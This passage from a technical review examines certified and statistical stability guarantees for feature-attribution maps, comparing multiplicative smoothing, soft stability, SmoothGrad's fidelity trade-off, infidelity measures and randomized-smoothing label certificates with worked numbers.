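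The proof is then a matter of counting. With $\lambda = 1/8$, each patch is visible in 8 of the 64 masks, so adding a patch to the selection can affect only those 8 runs. Class scores lie between 0 and 1, so no average score can move by more than 1/8. In general, adding $r$ patches moves a score by at most $\lambda r$, which makes $\lambda$ a Lipschitz constant for any base classifier. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two highest smoothed scores on the masked picture, the leading class stays ahead up to a radius of

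$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

If $\lambda = 1/8$ and the gap between the two scores is 0.6, the formula gives 2.4, so adding any two patches does not change the label.

The gap is at most 1, so the radius is at most $1/(2\lambda)$, which is four patches at $\lambda = 1/8$, two at 1/4 and one at 1/2. For masks that hide each patch independently, the same argument gives a slightly better bound and would allow five patches at $\lambda = 1/8$, but computing the exact average would take $2^{64}$ runs. Heavier masking raises the limit but makes the base classifier's task harder. When an explanation has already hidden 48 of 64 patches and MuS keeps an eighth of the remaining 16, the classifier receives two patches per run on average.

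Xue and colleagues also certify what they call decremental stability, in which up to $r$ unselected features disappear from the full picture. The formula is the same but uses the scores for the full picture instead of the masked one. These scores do not depend on the explanation, so every consistent explanation of a picture gets the same decremental radius. The proof would hold even if the highlighted features disappeared instead. This guarantee therefore describes the classifier and gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

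### What multiplicative smoothing achieved

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a ResNet-50 and the language model RoBERTa on masked inputs, then tested them on ImageNet pictures and on tweets labelled by sentiment. For the vision transformer, with the top quarter of features selected by SHAP and $\lambda = 1/8$, about 20% of 2,000 pictures had a consistent selection with a certified radius of at least 1% of the picture, according to the summary on DebugML, the project's blog. One patch is 1.6% of the picture, so the share of pictures whose label provably stays the same when one patch is added may be lower.

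The certificates are conservative. On 250 pictures, Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the label, and the selections often withstood additions of up to half of the picture. A failed search does not prove that no harmful addition exists, but the observed radii are much larger than the proven ones.

Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, more sharply for ResNet-50 than for the two transformers, though Xue and colleagues describe the overall loss as small. They also compared attribution methods by how many features each needed to select for the selection to be consistent and stable to one patch in both directions. SHAP tended to need the fewest and the plain gradient the most, but the differences were often slight, and Xue and colleagues do not consider them decisive. In a separate test on 250 images, random masking produced hard stability at a radius of one patch more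 often than adding noise to the pixel values did.

### Soft stability

Two of the three MuS authors later helped write *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which criticizes the method because its guarantees cover only the smoothed classifier, not the original one. The guarantees also go no further than $1/(2\lambda)$, because a Lipschitz constant must allow for the worst case over all images and masks.

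Extending the limit lowers accuracy. An early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* reports this loss for two off-the-shelf models, a vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and RoBERTa on tweets expressing one of four emotions. Fine-tuning on masked inputs, as Xue and colleagues did, might recover some of the accuracy.

| Keep-probability $\lambda$ | Most features a MuS certificate can cover | Vision transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
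|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | none | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

Jin and colleagues propose soft stability, which replaces "every addition" with a proportion. Let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ be the set of masks that add at most $r$ features to $\alpha$. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of these masks for which the original classifier $f$ gives the same label as for $\alpha$ itself:

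$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \text{ and } f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ have the same label}\big]$$

A rate of exactly 1 is hard stability. To estimate the rate, their Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) draws $N$ masks at random from $\Delta_r(\alpha)$, runs the classifier on each and counts how often the label stays the same. The method uses no smoothing and works with any classifier.

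Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples. For the estimate to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this is $2.996/0.02 = 149.8$, or 150 samples. This number does not depend on the size of the picture, the radius or the classifier. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 15,000 samples.

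A second version accepts an explanation only if every sample agrees. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the additions changed the label, $N$ samples would all agree with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

which for the same values is $2.303/0.105 = 21.9$, or 22 samples. Jin and colleagues present this as a way to certify hard stability. What 22 agreeing samples support is weaker, namely that at most 10% of the possible additions change the label. That is a statement about soft stability.

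### Results on pictures and text

Jin and colleagues tested SCA on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, each divided into 196 patches, and on 10,653 tweets, with every token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. They used 150 samples per estimate. Each explanation was the top 25% of features according to LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or MFABA, another gradient-based method, and the baseline was a random selection.

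On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the two gradient-based methods, and all four did better than random selection. MuS certificates separated the methods less clearly. On text, SCA did not clearly separate them either, and MuS certificates were sometimes competitive at small radii, though only with the heavy masking of $\lambda = 1/8$. The text results at large radii call for caution because many tweets are short, and once a tweet had no more tokens to reveal, Jin and colleagues repeated its last value.

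They report that SCA certifies much more than MuS, but the two curves they compare measure different things. The MuS curve gives the share of pictures whose explanation is hard-stable, meaning that no addition of up to $r$ features can change the label. The soft stability curve gives the share of additions that leave the label unchanged, averaged over all pictures. If 10% of the additions changed the label for every picture, the soft curve would be at 90% even though no explanation was hard-stable. The confidence level also applies to each estimate separately, so at any one radius, an average of up to 200 of the 2,000 pictures could have estimates that are off by more than 0.1.

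### Why mild masking helps

Although SCA needs no smoothing, Jin and colleagues found that some random masking generally raised the stability rate. They used $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, which is too mild for useful MuS certificates, and tested random selections of features from 200 pictures and 200 longer tweets. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 gained the most, and RoBERTa gained more than the vision transformer. The effect was strongest at small radii.

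In the draft's figures, the vision transformer's error rate rises from 10.7% to 19.1% at $\lambda = 0.5$, so their description of the loss of accuracy as minor can fit only values of $\lambda$ closer to 1. Their objection to MuS also applies here, because the improved rate is the masked classifier's, not the original's.

To explain the effect, Jin and colleagues write the class score for a fixed picture as a sum over groups of features. Each group $T$ contributes a fixed amount $\tilde h(T)$ if all its features are visible, and nothing otherwise:

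$$h(\alpha) = \sum_{T \subseteq \alpha} \tilde h(T)$$

If a network recognises a goldfish only when both an eye and a fin are visible, the sum has a single term, for that pair. Random masking leaves every feature in a group $T$ visible with probability $\lambda^{|T|}$, where $|T|$ is the number of features in the group, so averaging shrinks the group's contribution from $\tilde h(T)$ to $\lambda^{|T|}\,\tilde h(T)$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a single feature keeps 80% of its effect, a pair 64% and a group of ten only 11%. The number of groups that an addition can complete grows very quickly with the number of features added, and masking weakens the largest groups the most.

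From this they derive that if the original classifier's stability rate is at least $1 - Q/\gamma$, the masked classifier's rate is at least $1 - \lambda Q/\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is the distance from the score to the decision boundary, and $Q$ is the sum of the sizes of the contributions that new features can switch on, each weighted by how often a random addition switches it on.

The derivation has two faults. First, its $Q$ counts only groups made up entirely of new features, so it misses the pair that switches on when the fin appears and the eye is already visible. Counting such mixed groups repairs the bound and preserves the factor $\lambda$. The second fault is more serious. The bound keeps $\gamma$ fixed, although masking can also bring the score closer to the boundary. If every feature contributes on its own and a blank picture lies exactly on the boundary, masking multiplies both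 the changes in the score and its distance from the boundary by $\lambda$. No label then changes for any mask, and the stability rate stays the same.

The shrinkage of large groups relative to small ones is therefore a better explanation than the bound. But a higher rate is not always an improvement, because at $\lambda = 0$ the classifier always receives a blank image and its constant output is perfectly stable.

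### Random additions and the worst addition

A high stability rate does not bound the effect of the worst addition. In the image experiments, an explanation shows 49 patches and hides 147. The table gives the chance that SCA misses the addition that changes the label, assuming there is exactly one.

| Patches added | Possible additions | Stability rate | Chance that all 150 samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
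| Up to 1 | 147 | 99.3% | 36% |
| Up to 2 | 10,878 | 99.99% | 98.6% |
| Up to 3 | 529,543 | 99.9998% | 99.97% |

When all 150 samples agree, one can conclude with 90% confidence that at most 1.5% of the additions change the label. For additions of up to three patches, that means about 8,000 could still change it. In the example that opens Jin and colleagues' paper, adding three patches to an explanation changes the label from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef".

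For very small additions, stability can be checked exhaustively, without sampling or smoothing. Testing each hidden patch in turn takes 147 runs, fewer than SCA uses, and proves hard stability at a radius of 1 for the original classifier. Xue and colleagues checked every single patch this way when they compared masking with added noise. On their coarser grid, with 48 patches hidden, 1,176 runs are enough to check every addition of up to two patches, the largest radius MuS can certify at $\lambda = 1/4$. The MuS proof becomes valuable from three patches on, where it needs a $\lambda$ of 1/6 or less.

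The radius in soft stability is also easy to misread. There are far more ways to add ten patches than to add one, so at a radius of 10 about 93% of the samples add exactly ten, and practically none add just one. A patch that misleads the model only when it is added alone would go unnoticed. At a radius of 100, the typical sample adds about 74 patches, because there are more ways to choose roughly half of the 147 hidden patches than any other number. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, measuring the rate separately for each number of added patches and reporting the lowest.

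Jin and colleagues concede that their certificates are statistical and do not hold against an adversary, which may make them insufficient in some high-stakes settings. They defend the weaker question on practical grounds, and on their conference poster they call hard guarantees "too conservative to be useful". A single harmful addition among half a million limits the hard-stability radius as much as a hundred thousand would, whereas the stability rate distinguishes the two cases. In an example on DebugML, LIME and SHAP give similar-looking explanations of one picture, but when up to two patches are added, LIME's keeps its label 37% of the time and SHAP's 76%. Neither is hard-stable at that radius, so they would get the same rating under hard stability, even though SHAP's is clearly better supported.

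This is a good argument for using the rate to compare explanation methods, since no one is choosing the additions to cause harm. It is weaker when a person relies on one explanation, because they are unlikely to look at further patches at random. In a chest X-ray from Xue and colleagues, one added patch raises the model's confidence in pneumonia from 29.6% to 50.1%. A doctor would look first at the areas next to the highlighted region or at anything unusual elsewhere, and a rate averaged over all hidden patches may be a poor guide to those patches.

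## The view that smoothing buys stability at the cost of faithfulness

On the third view, heavy noise can make an attribution map arbitrarily stable, but only by removing information about the network. Similarly, hiding every feature from a classifier makes its output stable but uninformative.

Ye and Farnia (2025) formalize this trade-off in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*. They measure the loss from smoothing as fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. Fidelity in this sense is narrower than faithfulness because it assumes that the unsmoothed gradient is the right explanation. Much of the disagreement over the third view is about that assumption.

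### Stability when the training data changes

This argument concerns a different kind of stability from the certificates. Ye and Farnia keep the picture fixed and change the network's training data. Suppose two laboratories train the same architecture on different sets of retinal photographs to learn which features of the eye indicate anaemia. If their maps for the same patient highlight different regions, the maps reflect the particular training photographs more than the disease. Ye and Farnia note that this kind of stability does not imply robustness to attacks on the picture.

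Their stability error compares two training sets of $n$ examples that differ in a single example. For each resulting network, they take the distance between its map and the average map over all possible training sets. The stability error is the largest expected difference between the two distances. They bound it for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, in which the size of step $t$ is at most $c/t$. If $U$ is their bound for the plain gradient, the bound for SmoothGrad is

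$$U\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}$$

where $K$ depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices and $\beta$ limits how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change.

The bound shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, but more slowly than the $1/\sigma$ rate stated in the paper's introduction, which would require $\beta c = 0$. Doubling the noise lowers the bound by 29% when $\beta c = 1$ and by only 7% when $\beta c = 9$. Ye and Farnia also describe the extra factor as smaller than 1, which is true only if $\sigma$ exceeds $K$. For a network of $k$ layers whose weight matrices all have norm 1, $K$ is $1/(k-1)$, so with five layers the theorem shows no benefit until $\sigma$ exceeds 0.25.

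A more basic problem with measuring stability by distance is that smoothing shortens the map. For a score between 0 and 1, the gradient of the smoothed score is at most $0.4/\sigma$ long, by the limit given earlier. The smoothed maps of any two networks therefore lie within $0.8/\sigma$ of each other, even if one network recognises dogs and the other has random weights. Ye and Farnia use unbounded class scores, but their theorem caps the length of every noisy input, which has the same effect. Their result that the stability error vanishes under heavy noise would hold even if the maps never came to resemble each other.

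### Distance from the unsmoothed map

For the other side of the trade-off, Ye and Farnia prove that the fidelity error of SmoothGrad is at most

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ again depends on the weight matrices. The factor $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ is roughly the length of the noise vector. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and $\sigma = 0.15$, it is about 58. Each noisy copy thus lies far from the original picture, although no single pixel has moved much.

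This upper bound is very loose. If $P$ is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, the plain map and the smoothed map each have length at most $P$, so they are at most $2P$ apart. When every norm is at least 1, $\Lambda$ is at least $P$, and the bound at $\sigma = 0.15$ is at least $58P$. It drops below $2P$ only if $\sigma$ is under about 0.005, which is little more than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

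The error also need not grow with the noise just because its bound does. Smoothing leaves the gradient of a linear score unchanged at every noise scale. The gradient of a score such as $x^2$ varies from point to point, but smoothing leaves it unchanged too, because the changes on either side of the input cancel in the average. The bound does not reflect this cancellation because its proof averages the distances between maps instead of taking the distance between the averages.

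The bound fails for ReLU networks, which most of the experiments use. The proof assumes that the network's gradient changes gradually, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps. For example, a single ReLU unit has a gradient of 1 at an input just above zero, but about half of the noisy copies of that input fall below zero, where the gradient is 0. The smoothed gradient is therefore about 0.5 however little noise one adds. That is an error of about 0.5, while the proposition limits the error to $\sigma$.

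### How much the maps changed in experiments

The case for a trade-off therefore rests on the measurements. Retraining a network many times with one example changed would take too much computation, so Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate parts of the same dataset. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as $\sigma$ grew, the average distance between the two networks' maps steadily fell and their distance from the unsmoothed maps steadily rose.

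They also compared maps using two other measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. The second measure is the number of pixels that are among the 500 most important in both maps, divided by the number that are among the 500 most important in at least one. The table gives some results for ImageNet, with noise of 0.15 times the pixel range and 100 noisy copies. Swin-T is a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network.

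| Difference between the two networks | Map | SSIM: plain | SSIM: smoothed | Top-500 agreement: plain | Top-500 agreement: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training pictures | Integrated gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Training pictures | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Training procedure | Gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
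| Architecture (ResNet50, Swin-T) | Gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Architecture (Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T) | Integrated gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

Agreement on the top 500 pixels does not depend on the length of the maps, so this improvement is real. Smoothing raised agreement in every comparison, often roughly doubling it, but from a very low starting point. A value of 0.061 means that two networks with the same architecture shared about 57 of their 500 most important pixels, and 0.122 means they shared about 109. Chance alone would give about five. Even after smoothing, nearly four-fifths of the top pixels depended on which half-million pictures the network was trained on.

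SSIM usually improved too. Ye and Farnia explain the few exceptions by noting that smoothing sometimes changed one network's Grad-CAM map considerably but not the other's. They also report that the benefit on these two measures was greatest at a well-chosen noise scale, whereas the plain distance between maps kept falling as the noise increased, as one would expect if part of the fall came from the maps getting shorter.

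### Why some smoothing can make a map more faithful

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already argued that stability and faithfulness need not conflict. They judge a map by whether it predicts what the network does. If $\Phi$ is the map and someone subtracts a change $I$ from the picture, the map predicts that the class score will fall by $I^\top\Phi$. The infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over a chosen range of changes:

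$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Their sensitivity measure is the largest change in the map that a small change to the image can cause, estimated from 50 random changes. They rescaled each map to length 1 before measuring sensitivity and to the scale that gave the lowest infidelity before measuring infidelity, so shorter maps gained no advantage.

On handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient lowered sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Infidelity fell less on photographs, from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet. Sensitivity did not change on CIFAR-10 but halved on ImageNet. Yeh and colleagues then varied the amount of smoothing on the digits, drawing the noise uniformly from a box around the picture instead of from a Gaussian. As the box grew, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity first fell and then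 rose. Some smoothing therefore improved both measures, but too much made the map less faithful, as the third view predicts.

At low noise, the two papers disagree on the direction of the effect. Fidelity error starts at zero without noise, and smoothing can only raise it, whereas infidelity can fall. The reason becomes clear if the changes $I$ are themselves Gaussian, with standard deviation $s$. By the gradient identity from the section on the shared mathematics, the map with the lowest infidelity is then exactly $\nabla F_s(x)$, the SmoothGrad map with noise scale $s$, and every other map does worse by

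$$s^2\,\|\Phi - \nabla F_s(x)\|^2$$

For the plain gradient, the distance in this expression is SmoothGrad's fidelity error at that picture, so both measures contain the same distance between the plain and smoothed maps. This distance adds to the smoothed map's error in Ye and Farnia's measure, but to the plain map's error in infidelity.

The expression also explains why infidelity falls and then rises as the noise scale grows. With Gaussian changes, infidelity is lowest when the noise scale matches the size of the changes whose effects the map should predict. With too little noise, the map describes only behaviour very close to the picture, and with too much, it averages over behaviour too far away. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is best in the limit of tiny changes to single pixels, where the two measures agree.

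They illustrate the difference with a score that depends on two inputs, $a$ and $b$, but responds to only one at a time, switching whenever the gap between them crosses a whole number. At $a = 20$ and $b = 11.9$, the score is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, which suggests that $b$ is irrelevant. But raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the score to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide neighbourhood gives a value close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts this increase. If $b$ rises by only 0.05, the score stays at 16, as the plain gradient predicts, while the averaged map wrongly predicts a slight increase. Which map is more faithful therefore depends on the size of the change.

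This gives a reason to distrust a very erratic map. If the network's output hardly differs between two nearby pictures but their maps predict very different effects for the same change, at least one of the predictions must be wrong. Yeh and colleagues prove that whenever a map is much more sensitive than the network, its infidelity must be at least a certain amount somewhere near the picture.

They also prove conditions under which smoothing must lower infidelity. The network's output has to vary much less across the neighbourhood than the map's predictions do, and the errors at neighbouring points should partly cancel. If $C_1$ measures the first condition and $C_2$ the second, the smoothed map's infidelity is at most $C_2/(1-2\sqrt{C_1})$ times the average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps nearby. They allow $C_1$ up to 0.71, but the proof works only below 0.25, because the denominator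 is zero or negative from there on. With $C_1 = 0.01$, the bound shows an improvement only if $C_2$ is below 0.8.

Lower infidelity does not guarantee that people learn more from a map. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network to rely on the image and another on the caption. Sixteen people looked at the maps and guessed which half the network used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with integrated gradients, all close to chance. With 32 guesses for each method, each result differs from the next by one correct answer. With a map designed to predict the effect of removing either half, people were right 88% of the time. The noise in SmoothGrad changes each pixel independently, so it is poorly suited to a question about whole regions.

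### Noisy copies outside the range of real pictures

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so adding it to an image can push pixel values outside their valid range. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often this happens in SmoothGrad with $\sigma$ equal to 0.2 times the pixel range. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every image was affected. Averaging over more noisy copies does not remove this problem, because the average converges to a value that includes the network's responses to images with invalid pixel values.

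Their alternative, AdaptGrad, chooses a separate noise scale for each input value. For pixels between 0 and 1, the recommended setting makes the scale equal to the distance to the nearer limit divided by 2.24. A mid-grey value of 0.5 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.22, a dark value of 0.1 gets 0.045, and pure black or white gets none. Zhou and colleagues intended to keep at least 95% of the noisy values in range, but their formula keeps at least 97.5%.

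AdaptGrad's maps look more detailed and are somewhat sparser. On a standard measure of sparseness, where higher values mean that fewer pixels dominate, AdaptGrad scored 0.561 on the VGG16 network, the plain gradient 0.542 and SmoothGrad 0.533. Out-of-range copies may not be what caused SmoothGrad's remaining specks, though, because AdaptGrad also uses less noise overall. If pixel values were evenly spread, its average noise scale would be about 0.11, compared with 0.2 for SmoothGrad. Comparing AdaptGrad with SmoothGrad at the lower scale would separate the two effects. A sparser map is also not necessarily more faithful, since it can concentrate on a few irrelevant pixels.

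Cohen's theorem and the gradient identity both require the noise distribution to stay the same when the picture changes. AdaptGrad's noise depends on the picture, so its map is generally not the gradient of any smoothed score, and the bounds from the shared mathematics do not apply to it.

### Comparing maps from trained and randomised networks

If smoothing had removed everything specific to the network, replacing the trained weights with random ones would not change the map. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this comparison in 2018 as a sanity check for attribution maps. Ye and Farnia report that SmoothGrad passed it in experiments.

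Yeh and colleagues showed that the result depends on how the map is displayed. They randomised the final layer of a ResNet-50 and calculated the rank correlation between the maps before and after, where 1 means the pixels rank in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Map | Correlation with signs | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
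| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.16 | 0.62 |

SmoothGrad depended on the trained layer slightly more than the plain gradient did when the maps kept their signs, but a large part of every map survived the randomisation when the signs were removed. Some of what survived probably comes from the picture itself, because Yeh and colleagues multiplied their ImageNet maps by the pixel values, and some from the earlier layers, which kept their trained weights. Still, most software displays absolute values, and the certified maps of Levine and colleagues start from them, so a viewer of such a map may be seeing partly the outlines of the picture instead of the reasons for the decision.

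Passing the check is a low standard, because it shows that a map depends on the trained weights but not that it describes their effect correctly. Ye and Farnia do not establish how the result changes with $\sigma$, which would matter most to a defender of the third view.

### Explaining the smoothed classifier instead

The main reply to the third view is that it compares the map with the wrong network. If the smoothed classifier is the one in use, and it averages the same score as the map, then the idealised SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of that classifier's score. The fidelity error then measures the map's distance from the gradient of the unsmoothed network, which is not in use, so the objection no longer applies.

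Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2022), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, describe SmoothGrad as possibly less faithful to the standard network but more faithful to its smoothed counterpart. As evidence, they measure how much of the attribution falls inside a box marking the object in 1,500 ImageNet pictures. On a standard ResNet50, the share was 0.47 for the plain gradient and 0.55 for SmoothGrad. On a network trained to resist attacks, the shares were 0.60 and 0.62. Smoothing raised the share less on the robust network, which fits the idea that SmoothGrad's cleaner maps on a standard network reflect a different, more robust classifier.

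Wang and colleagues use the geometry of decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes, to explain why robust networks have cleaner maps. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it lies along the shortest path to a different label. In a ReLU network, the gradient is perpendicular to the extension of some flat piece of boundary, which may be far from the image. But if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, it differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to that point. The maps of a network whose gradient changes slowly therefore describe its nearest boundary well.

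They tested this by searching for the nearest adversarial example and comparing the gradient there with the gradient at the original picture. For ImageNet, the average difference was 8.48 for a standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robust ones. For CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.96 to 1.23. These are again plain distances, and robust networks tend to have shorter gradients, so the figures overstate how much better the directions agree. Their theorem on randomized smoothing covers only one-layer networks and has the same weakness. Its upper bound on the difference between two smoothed gradients falls as $\sigma$ grows, but the gradients themselves also shorten.

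The reply works for the original, signed SmoothGrad, but the short-range curvature bound is the only guarantee on that map's direction. It does not extend to Sparsified SmoothGrad, which has a better certificate but is no longer a gradient. Deploying the smoothed classifier therefore settles what the explanation describes, but the explanation's stability still needs separate evidence.

### Robust predictions and unstable maps

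A certificate for the label does not cover the map, and in one experiment, training for stable labels barely made the map more stable. Levine and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits in the usual way and another on adversarial examples, so that its labels would resist attack. They then attacked the gradient maps of both. With K set to a quarter of the pixels, the top-K overlap was 57.3% for the ordinary network and 58.5% for the robust one. Training that targeted the map directly raised the overlap to more than 80%, but did not provide a certificate.

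The robust network in this experiment was not a smoothed classifier, so the result does not refute the reply about deployment. The attack was also severe, since a Euclidean change of 10 spread evenly over 784 pixels moves each pixel by 0.36. A weaker attack might have separated the two networks more clearly.

Yeh and colleagues found a much larger benefit from adversarial training on the same kind of digits, with the sensitivity of the gradient map falling from 2.32 to 0.21. However, they tried random changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, whereas Levine and colleagues searched for the most damaging change. The measures also differ. Two maps of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so 2.32 suggests that Yeh and colleagues had not rescaled the maps to length 1 in this test. Part of the improvement may therefore come from shorter gradients, which would not affect top-K overlap. The experiment by Levine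 and colleagues is the better guide to what an attacker could do to a displayed map.

Another way to avoid the fidelity objection is to build the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes the label from those concepts alone, so the concept scores are part of the calculation rather than a separate account of it. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this design also makes predictions more robust.

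They compared a standard ResNet-50 classifier with a concept bottleneck version built on the same underlying network. They added Gaussian noise to the numbers from which an image generator produces a picture, rather than to pixels. Cohen's theorem then certifies the label against changes to those numbers. In a second test, they randomly switched concepts on or off inside the generator and certified how many switches the label could withstand.

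On pictures of 200 bird species, the standard classifier generally had a larger certified radius than the bottleneck model under Gaussian noise, especially at higher noise scales. Under concept switches, the bottleneck model's radius was similar or smaller. On RIVAL-10, a simpler ten-class dataset, both models reached 100% accuracy under Gaussian noise and had nearly identical radii. Harder versions of that dataset gave mixed results. Overall, the bottleneck did not generally improve certified robustness, but it did not consistently reduce it either.

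The results were different for deliberate attacks, where the bottleneck model resisted changes to the generator's input numbers better than the standard model but was more vulnerable to changes to the concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck makes a model less sensitive to one kind of change and more sensitive to another. They used generated pictures and added concept layers to networks that were already trained, so models that learn their concepts from the start may behave differently.

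## How much noise each use needs, and how large the guarantees are

Papers on labels and papers on explanations rarely state noise and attack sizes in the same units, which makes it hard to see how much their guarantees differ. Converted to the same units, the certified radii for explanation maps are several times smaller than those for labels. Even the largest certified radii for labels are barely as large as the smaller attacks that researchers have used against explanations.

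### The two literatures in the same units

Grey levels, the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, are a convenient common unit. If a change of Euclidean size $r$ spreads evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet picture, each value moves by $r/\sqrt{150{,}528} = r/388$ on a 0-to-1 scale, or about $0.66r$ grey levels.

| Use | Noise scale σ | Noisy copies | Certified radius | The same radius in grey levels on every value | What stays the same |
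|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.10–0.20 | 50 | none | none | nothing guaranteed |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad (Levine and colleagues) | 0.15 in the worked example | 8,192 | 0.03 | 0.02 | a minimum share of the top pixels |
| Votes on each pixel (Anani and colleagues) | 0.15 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | the majority vote on each certified pixel |
| Randomized smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.25 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.33 | the label |
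| Randomized smoothing | 0.50 | 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.66 | the label |
| Randomized smoothing | 1.00 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 1.3 | the label |

Smilkov and colleagues chose the SmoothGrad settings by eye. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range kept the map sharp without losing the structure of the picture, though the best level varied between pictures. They saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies.

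A change is faintest when it is spread evenly across all values, but the same radius also covers stronger changes to fewer values. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of the full 255 levels to one value, 25 levels to each of 100 values, or 8 levels to each of 1,000 values. A radius of 0.10 covers changes a tenth as large, such as 2.5 levels to each of 100 values. Turning a single white pixel black changes three colour values by the full range, a distance of 1.73. The label certificate at radius 2.0 covers this change, but both map certificates are much too small.

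The smallest and largest attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues change each value by up to 1 and 8 grey levels, which on a standard picture amounts to distances of up to 1.5 and 12.2. These maximum distances are about 15 and 120 times the radius of the pixel certificates. With the 75% vote threshold that Anani and colleagues use, covering a distance of 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of 18, on values that run from 0 to 1. An explanation may well survive an attack outside its certified radius, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

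### Why more noise helps only while the vote stays decisive

Cohen's theorem gives a certified radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $p_A$ is the leading label's share of the votes. Adding noise increases $\sigma$ but usually lowers $p_A$. If a label has 90% of the votes at $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is 0.32. Doubling the noise enlarges the radius only if the label keeps more than 74% of the votes. For a two-class linear classifier, the two effects cancel exactly, so the radius does not depend on $\sigma$.

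Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 for each noise scale and tested it on 500 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Noise scale σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
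| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

(The paper's summary table credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to $\sigma = 0.50$, but its detailed results show that this classifier certifies nothing at that distance.)

No single noise scale is best at every radius. Raising it from 0.25 to 1.00 makes it possible to certify predictions against a change of two grey levels in every value, but lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points. At that radius, the classifier's prediction is both correct and certified for about one picture in eight.

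Attribution maps have no accuracy figure that shows when the noise is too strong. Ye and Farnia's fidelity error rises with the noise, but it can't distinguish lost information from removed specks, as discussed in the previous section. This may be why recommended noise levels for maps are still based on how the maps look.

### Networks that never saw noise in training

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy pictures, which an ordinary training set does not contain. Cohen and colleagues point out that practically all noisy copies lie in a region that ordinary photographs do not occupy, so they added noise to the training pictures at the same scale σ as the test noise. Certified accuracy fell when the two scales differed, and it fell further when the training noise was weaker than the test noise.

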